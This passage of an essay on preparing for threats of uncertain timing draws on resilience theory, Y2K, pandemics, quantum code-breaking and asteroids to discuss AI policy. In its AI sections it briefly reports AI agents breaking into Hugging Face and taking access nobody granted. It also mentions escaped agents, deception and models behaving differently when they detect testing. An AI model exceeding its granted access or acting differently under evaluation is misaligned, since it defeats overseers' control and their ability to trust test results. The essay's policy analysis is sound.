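All these triggers depend on someone naming the danger in advance. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky used the term anticipation for predicting and preventing particular dangers. He contrasted it with resilience, which means coping with unexpected dangers once they appear and learning from them. He thought that anticipation makes sense for well-understood dangers, but that societies facing great uncertainty should rely mostly on resilience. Money spent on preventing the wrong disaster is not available when a different one happens.

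Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and they doubt that experts will ever agree on its risks. Governments should therefore prefer policies that stay useful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor sort these policies into four groups:

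- strengthening society in general, for example by protecting the free press;
- building knowledge and skill, for example by hiring technical experts into government;
- specific defences that help on any view of AI, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers;
- spreading power more widely, for example through competition and openly released models.

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies. By the table above, this is too strong, because money spent on an early warning system is wasted if there is nothing to warn of. But the regret is small, and many of the measures would also help with ordinary crime or cyberattacks.

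They acknowledge that the fourth group could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but they still cautiously recommend it and want governments to be ready to change course. A government that changed course could stop encouraging competition, but it couldn't undo the release of an open model.

They have a good argument against relying entirely on restricting access. If safety depends on a few companies keeping their models secure, one leak can defeat it, and society will have neglected its other defences. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that institutions need resilience to cope with AI's more diffuse effects as well as possible catastrophes.

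### Antifragility

A robust system withstands a shock, and a resilient one recovers from it. In *Antifragile* (2012), Taleb adds a third category, the antifragile, for things that improve when exposed to shocks, as muscles do with exercise. Jin and Lee (2025) argue in *Position* that AI safety should have this property.

They define this with a measure of regret. In each round, developers choose the policy that looks best according to their current picture of the world. The regret Δ is the gap between the value of that policy and the value of the best one available. After T rounds, the average is

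average regret = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T) / T.

A system is antifragile if its running average of regret falls over time and fragile if it rises. For example, regrets of 10, 6 and 2 give running averages of 10, 8 and 6, so the system is antifragile. Developers can lower the average by looking for unfamiliar failures and correcting their understanding of the world after each one, instead of relying on a single test before release.

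The definition is broader than Taleb's idea, because a company that improved through study, without any shocks, would also count as antifragile. The average is also hard to measure, because nobody knows the best possible policy. If developers estimate the average from the failures they have seen, they can make the turkey's mistake and conclude that things are improving just before the largest failure. Jin and Lee accept that rare feedback and fast-adapting attackers leave the problem open.

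They want deliberate shocks only where people can recover from the results, such as in simulations or on isolated computers. This condition is essential, but OpenAI didn't meet it in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### When the first failure may be the last

Resilience and antifragility both require people to survive their failures. Suppose a society needs to experience ten failures before it learns to use a technology safely. If each failure has a 0.1% chance of being irreversible, the chance that at least one is irreversible is about 1%. That chance rises to about 10% if each failure has a 1% chance, and to 65% if each has a 10% chance. Learning from failure is therefore a good strategy when nearly all failures are recoverable, but reckless when many may not be.

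Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI system would have to perform reliably in less important work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. A system that took its instructions too literally would fail there, where its mistakes would do little harm. They consider deception an engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to detect it. They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero.

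Their argument works best for access that people grant deliberately, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face took access nobody had granted them. But the attack also supports the case for resilience, because Hugging Face discovered it, investigated it and reported no effect on most customers. A society can learn from incidents like this as long as they keep coming before anything worse.

You can't know that small failures will come first, so the few kinds of failure that may be irreversible have to be prevented without waiting to learn from smaller ones. Prevention doesn't require a predicted date. A properly isolated test network limits what an agent can do, whether in 2027 or 2040, and restrictions on dangerous pathogens help whether an attacker uses AI or a textbook. Resilience is still necessary because any of these measures may fail.

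### Preparations for many scenarios

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider whether most preparation could wait until AI can help with it. They think AI might produce a century's worth of technological progress within a decade, and that this is more likely than not to begin this century. A sceptic could say that people need only make sure superintelligent AI does what they want, then ask it to solve everything else.

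MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, there is little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find much faster. But they argue that other work can't wait:

- Some dangers could arrive before AI is able to help with them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize power, and more advanced AI would then be under its control.
- Some opportunities close early. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and the last major treaty on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years.
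- Institutions and people change slowly. Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials need time to learn a subject.
- Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of a vast future to a 20% chance of all of it, but the winner would have no reason to share afterwards.

They favour measures that would help with many problems at once, such as letting civil servants use advanced AI securely and developing AI tools that check arguments. They also suggest agreeing now on a threshold that would show rapid change has begun, such as AI doing half of machine learning researchers' work. An agreed threshold could stop people from dismissing each small step, but someone outside the companies would have to be able to measure whether it had been reached.

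MacAskill and Moorhouse say that much of this preparation would waste little if it proved unnecessary. That is true of training officials, but less true of some of their other ideas. They discuss starting the rapid change earlier so that it takes longer and its fastest phase is slower. In the example at the start of this section, every plan has its worst result when the technology arrives early, so starting earlier would be a gamble that the slower pace is worth the lost preparation time.

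### Emergency plans for AI

An emergency plan is one of the cheaper preparations, and it doesn't require a forecast. It should specify what triggers it, who takes charge, what they do in the first hours and how they decide that the emergency is over. In an AI emergency, officials might need to cut off an escaped agent's access to computing power or keep payments working without the internet. They would also need to know which company to call, including at night.

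Much of governments' public preparation is about sharing information. The US cybersecurity agency CISA ran a federal exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024 and published a guide to sharing information about them in January 2025. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for agencies to include AI in their incident response plans. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents.

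These rules help governments learn from an incident, but a report after 15 days is too late to stop an incident that lasts five days, as the Hugging Face attack did. Even a 24-hour deadline doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed the problem, and OpenAI at first didn't notice that attack. Governments therefore need their own ways to detect escaped agents, and people with the legal authority to act before the cause is certain.

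Exercises can show whether these plans work. A government could give its officials a scenario in which an AI agent is spreading through hospital networks and the developer isn't answering. It would soon find out whether anyone has the authority to disconnect the hospitals, and whether patients could still get their medicine afterwards.

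## What happened when societies prepared, or failed to?

Exercises test a plan against an imagined emergency. Real events are a harder test, but judging a preparation also requires knowing what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Four threats that people identified in advance still provide some evidence: the year-2000 computer problem, pandemics, quantum computers that could break encryption, and asteroids.

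### The year-2000 problem

For decades programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 many programs would read the year as 1900. Nobody knew how many would miscalculate a payment or stop working. The date was certain, but the consulting firm Gartner expected only some of the failures to happen at midnight and the rest to occur over several years.

American governments and businesses spent about $100 billion on the problem, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. That was about 1% of a year's GDP. Estimates of worldwide spending ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion. By the break-even rule, the American money was well spent if it prevented expected losses of more than $100 billion. The real threshold was somewhat lower, because some of the money bought new systems that companies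 would soon have needed anyway.

Very little went wrong. Some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and an outage hit Hong Kong's futures exchange. The committee concluded that the spending had been justified, because the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999 pointed to a serious threat. This is a fair defence of the decision, but it doesn't show that the money prevented a disaster.

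In September 1999 the same committee worried about breakdowns in China, Russia, Italy and several oil-producing nations, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. No major breakdowns followed, even though most analysts agreed that Italy, Spain and Russia had spent less per head on preparing than the United States. Robin Lee, a Harvard student, wrote in January 2000 that Italy had done "just fine" and that anyone who thought all the American money was well spent was gullible.

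The Senate committee offered four explanations:

- Outsiders knew little about how much these countries relied on computers, or how well they had prepared.
- Late starters made many repairs in the last two months of 1999, with tools and experience from countries that had begun earlier.
- Multinational companies influenced how well their host countries prepared.
- Companies had extra staff on standby or switched to manual operation.

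These explanations are all plausible, and the second implies that early American spending helped other countries. But the committee needed them only because its forecast had failed, and another of its findings suggests that the danger was smaller than expected. In late 1998 analysts expected 2 to 3% of the chips embedded in other equipment to fail, but tests at the end of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%.

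Some failures abroad may have gone unreported. According to Deseret News, Senator Bob Bennett, the committee's chairman, said many people were too embarrassed to discuss theirs. Embarrassment could explain missing reports of billing errors, but a country can't easily hide a national blackout.

Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee, also defended the Y2K spending. He argued that company boards would not have let firms waste hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000). But boards could all overspend if they relied on the same alarming forecasts and feared the same lawsuits.

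Slate wrote in 2009 that no government, private or academic agency had since looked into the question, though the economist John Quiggin had done so in 2005. He argued that for most systems it would have been enough to repair whatever failed. This is more plausible for a payroll program than for a bank's payment system, where errors can spread to other banks. Italy spent less than the United States, but it did spend something, so its experience is evidence that the United States could have spent less, not that it could have ignored the problem.

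### Why a prevented disaster looks like a false alarm

If preparation works, nothing happens, just as if there had been no danger. This is often called the preparedness paradox. Suppose people think a threat has a 50% chance of being real, and their preparations would stop nine out of ten real disasters. If nothing happens, the chance that the threat was real falls only to 47%. If their preparations would stop only two out of ten, it falls to 17%.

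The better a country prepares, the less it learns when nothing happens. Italy's quiet New Year was more informative than the United States' if Italy really was less prepared and just as exposed, but each of the committee's four explanations gives a reason to doubt that it was both.

Bruce McConnell directed the International Y2K Cooperation Center, set up under the United Nations to coordinate work on the problem. According to USINFO (2000), he said that the problem would have disrupted daily life in many parts of the world and that the work had averted a crisis. He may have been right, but an official in his position could have said the same even if the danger had not been real.

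### Pandemics

Before 2020, experts widely expected another pandemic but could not say when. Influenza had caused four since 1918. Coronaviruses had also caused deadly outbreaks of SARS in 2003 and MERS from 2012. In 2016 a commission convened by the US National Academy of Medicine recommended that the world spend an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparing, or about 60 cents a person.

General warnings were easy to ignore. Day and Dennis, a marketing professor and a management consultant, describe a 2015 report that warned New Zealand's government and businesses that a pandemic could disrupt their supply chains. It recommended cheap measures, such as finding out which suppliers and transport routes were at risk, but neither the government nor the companies made noticeable changes. Day and Dennis use the term "paradox of preparedness" for a different problem from the one above, in which people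 ignore a credible warning because the timing of the threat is uncertain.

Toyota was better prepared because the Fukushima earthquake and tsunami had cut off its supplies in 2011. After that, it required suppliers to hold up to six months' worth of chips. Day and Dennis report that Toyota ran at 92% of capacity in the first half of 2021, compared with 60% at Ford and General Motors. The stock only delayed the disruption, though, and Toyota had to make large production cuts that September.

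The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on how well prepared they were for epidemics. It ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, and both then had high death rates from Covid-19. A 2020 study of wealthy countries found that the index didn't predict how well they handled the pandemic. A study of 177 countries, published in *The Lancet* in 2022, also found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. It did find that infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and one another.

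In 2023 another group reached a different conclusion in *BMJ Global Health*. When they used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, and adjusted for age, countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates. Both changes matter because high-scoring countries are often rich, with older populations and better records. A country that records all of its 1,000 deaths per million people appears to have done worse than one that records only 600 of its 3,000.

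The later study corrects two real errors, so I would give it more weight on whether preparation helped at all. <br>

Even on those figures, the United States did much worse than its first-place ranking suggested. The index measured a country's abilities, such as running laboratories, but not whether its leaders would use them in time.

South Korea learned from its failure to contain MERS in 2015, when a traveller brought the virus into the country and it spread through hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. Afterwards the government gave investigators stronger powers to trace contacts and created a fast route for approving new tests in an emergency. Officials met test manufacturers in late January 2020 and approved the first Covid-19 test about a week later. By the end of that year, South Korea had recorded about 18 deaths per million people, compared with about 1,100 in the United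 Kingdom.

The MERS reforms explain the quick testing well, but not the whole difference. New Zealand had no MERS outbreak and ranked 35th in the index, yet it recorded only 25 deaths in 2020 after closing its borders.

The United Kingdom had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported in July 2024 that the government had planned mainly for influenza, under a 2011 strategy that it never properly updated. The strategy focused on coping with a pandemic's effects and gave too little thought to stopping its spread. Officials had also held exercises, including one on MERS in 2016, but did not act on many of the lessons. This supports Wildavsky's warning about spending on the wrong disaster, although acting on those lessons would have corrected part of the mistake.

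Research on messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines helped in the response to COVID-19 without depending on a correct forecast of the pandemic. These vaccines carry genetic instructions for making part of a virus, so developers can target a new virus by changing the instructions. Scientists had worked on the method for decades, and research on MERS had shown them how to stabilise the viral protein that the vaccine would carry instructions for. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. Moderna began human trials in March, and the United Kingdom approved the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech in December.

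A 2023 study in the *BMJ* put US public investment in mRNA vaccine research before the pandemic at $337 million. Another study estimated that Covid-19 vaccines of all kinds prevented 14 to 20 million deaths in their first year of use. The return looks enormous, but a fair estimate would also count the money spent on vaccine methods that failed.

### Encryption and a computer that doesn't exist yet

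In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break RSA, a widely used form of public-key encryption. Since then, the only uncertainty has been when such a computer will be built.

In *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts when such a machine would exist. The average answer was a 28 to 49% chance within 10 years and 51 to 70% within 15. The experts chose from broad bands, one of which ran from 30 to 70%. The two ends of each average come from a pessimistic and an optimistic reading of the same answers, so the ranges are not confidence intervals.

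A year earlier, the ten-year range had been 14 to 34%. In a review that shares the survey's title, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Ivezic (2026) warns that two or three people changing bands could noticeably move the average. The number of respondents had also fallen from 37 to 26 in two years, and none was based in China. Ivezic runs a consulting firm in this field and promotes his own method of tracking progress, but these criticisms are sound.

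Estimates of the machine's required size have changed even faster. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which make frequent errors, so a machine must combine many physical qubits into each reliable "logical" one. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) puts the requirement at one to a few thousand logical qubits, but hundreds of thousands to millions of physical ones. The main published estimates are:

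| Published | Encryption broken | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA, 2048-bit key | 20 million | 8 hours | grid of qubits with a 0.1% error rate |
| 2025 | RSA, 2048-bit key | under 1 million | under a week | same as in 2019 |
| March 2026 | elliptic curve, 256-bit key | under 500,000 | minutes | superconducting qubits with a 0.1% error rate |
| 2026 | RSA, 2048-bit key | under 100,000 | – | more efficient error correction, on aggressive assumptions |
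| October 2026 | RSA, 2048-bit key | 22,593 | 3.14 days | "cat" qubits, a different design |

The first two rows are the easiest to compare. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) reduced Gidney's own 2019 estimate of the qubits needed twentyfold, without assuming better hardware. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) puts the largest machines at about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits. A machine that could break RSA would need about 18,000 times as many qubits as these on the 2019 estimate, but about 900 times as many on the 2025 estimate. A forecaster who tracked only the size of the machines would have missed this change.

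The third row comes from *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* by Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026). They withheld the details of their attack but published a mathematical proof that they had it. The last row comes from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026). Nobody has built a machine on the scale any of these estimates requires.

The estimates could also be too low. According to *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026), the error rates of real superconducting machines imply a median requirement about 4.6 times the conventional figure, with a 90% interval that spans a factor of about 40. That interval doesn't account for new algorithms, which produced most of the past reductions in the estimates.

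Governments have set deadlines for replacing vulnerable encryption without waiting for agreement on when quantum computers will be able to break it. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first replacement encryption methods in August 2024 and a final timetable in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), the most sensitive federal systems must use new methods for exchanging keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. NIST will disallow the old methods under its standards after 2035. The European Union wants operators of critical infrastructure to finish switching by the end of 2030, and Google is aiming for 2029.

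These deadlines are tight. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that earlier changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years after a standard was published. At that pace, this one would finish between 2034 and 2044, but the experts estimate a 28 to 49% chance that the machine will exist by the end of 2035. In 2024 the White House estimated that the change would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years for federal civilian systems, somewhat less than the government spent on the year-2000 problem. But The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026) says that congressional auditors found, in an October 2026 report, that agencies had not prepared adequately.

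Waiting for an attack is especially harmful here because eavesdroppers have already recorded messages. Ari Schwartz, a cybersecurity specialist at a law firm, told congressional staff in November that policymakers often pay for security only after an incident. "If we do that in this case, we lose," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*. He gave the year-2000 work as the example to follow. The comparison is good for the scale of the work but weaker for the deadline, because the year-2000 deadline could not be postponed.

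### Asteroids

Astronomers can calculate the chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth. In December 2024 astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across and large enough to devastate a city. By late January its chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%, the threshold at which an international network issues a warning. NASA's estimate reached 3.1% on 18 February 2025 and fell below 0.01% within a week.

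It is normal for an asteroid's estimated chance of impact to rise and then collapse. Suppose the asteroid could cross the Earth's path anywhere along a line 1.3 million kilometres long. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so it covers 1% of that line. If new observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. When the line shrinks again, it usually no longer includes the Earth. About 97 in every 100 asteroids with a 3% chance of impact should miss, so even accurate forecasts would produce many false alarms.

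Planetary defence has also been tested in space. In September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The mission cost about $325 million. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds in the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit, and the collision shortened the orbit by about 33 minutes. Engineers could compare the orbit before and after, so they didn't have to guess what would have happened without the collision.

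Deflecting an asteroid this way still requires early warning. A push that changes an asteroid's speed by one centimetre a second moves it about 315 kilometres in a year, so moving it by the Earth's radius would take about 20 years. The shift is often a few times larger because the push also changes the asteroid's orbit. Astronomers have found over 90% of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre wide, but fewer than half of those over 140 metres. In February 2013, on a day when astronomers were watching a different asteroid pass the Earth, an undetected one about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured about 1,500 people.

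### Do voters reward preparation?

Politicians may get little credit for successful preparation if it is invisible. Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, using data on disaster damage, federal spending and presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in the 3,141 US counties. They compared changes within each county and accounted for national trends in each election.

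Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or one extra vote for about every $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes. On average, the federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

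Healy and Malhotra also estimated that when preparedness spending rose by 1% over two election cycles, disaster damage fell by about 0.1% in the next. Because damage was so much larger than spending, each extra dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle. The benefits continue in later years but shrink as flood defences and other works wear out. After allowing for this and for interest, they put the total value of each extra dollar at about $15.

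The statistical margin of error alone puts the $15 estimate anywhere from roughly $3 to $27, though even the low end is well above the cost. The estimate is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra note that the next project would probably return less if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones.

The invisibility of its benefits may not be the main reason voters ignored preparedness. Healy and Malhotra divided relief into payments to individuals and collective spending, such as clearing debris, and found that voters rewarded only the payments. Debris removal is easy to see, so voters may just be responding to money they receive themselves. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that the public supports preparedness more than legislators think. Both findings could be right, because a voter can favour flood defences and still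 not notice which president paid for them.

Before 2000, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the Senate committee's first report, also observed that repair costs were hard to justify to taxpayers or shareholders. The fixed date helped overcome this, because a manager who delayed repairs would soon have to answer for it.

### What carries over to a technology without a date

Transformative AI is harder to prepare for than any of these threats because it lacks most of what made them manageable:

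| Threat | Date | How the harm would happen | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-2000 problem | known exactly | known, but not where | smaller date errors |
| Pandemic | unknown, with several a century | broadly known | many |
| Quantum code-breaking | disputed, within decades | known | earlier changes of encryption |
| Asteroid impact | calculable once someone finds the asteroid | known | many |
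| Transformative AI | disputed | disputed | none on that scale |

Knowing what you depend on helps you prepare for any disruption. Many organisations discovered before 2000 that they had no accurate list of their computer systems, and agencies now need similar lists to replace their encryption. A hospital that knows which of its systems rely on AI, and how to work without them, is better protected whenever a disruption comes. Flexible abilities also help with unforeseen threats, as mRNA research did with a virus nobody had seen. For AI, the nearest equivalents are probably skilled investigators and tools for monitoring AI agents, though nobody yet knows whether they would work against much more capable systems.

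South Korea's experience is relevant to the AI incidents of 2026. An outbreak there that killed 38 people led to legal powers and procedures that were still in place five years later. The British exercises led to much less. A near miss is therefore most likely to help if governments turn its lessons into law or routine practice while people still remember it.

Engineers could correct a date or replace an encryption method and then test the result, but no known repair would make every future AI system safe. DART's success is also only a partial guide, because some AI models, unlike an asteroid, can tell when they are being tested and could behave differently as a result.

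Countries that started late on the year-2000 problem could borrow other people's tools and repair what failed. If an AI system caused irreversible harm everywhere at once, there would be no less-prepared country to serve as a comparison, as Italy did, and no later chance to copy the countries that had prepared.

AI developers also have a commercial incentive to resist precautions, because they profit from the technology that others want to restrict. Nobody profited from leaving the year-2000 bug unfixed, and nobody profits from asteroid impacts. With AI, even people who agree about the danger may disagree about who should pay for the precautions.
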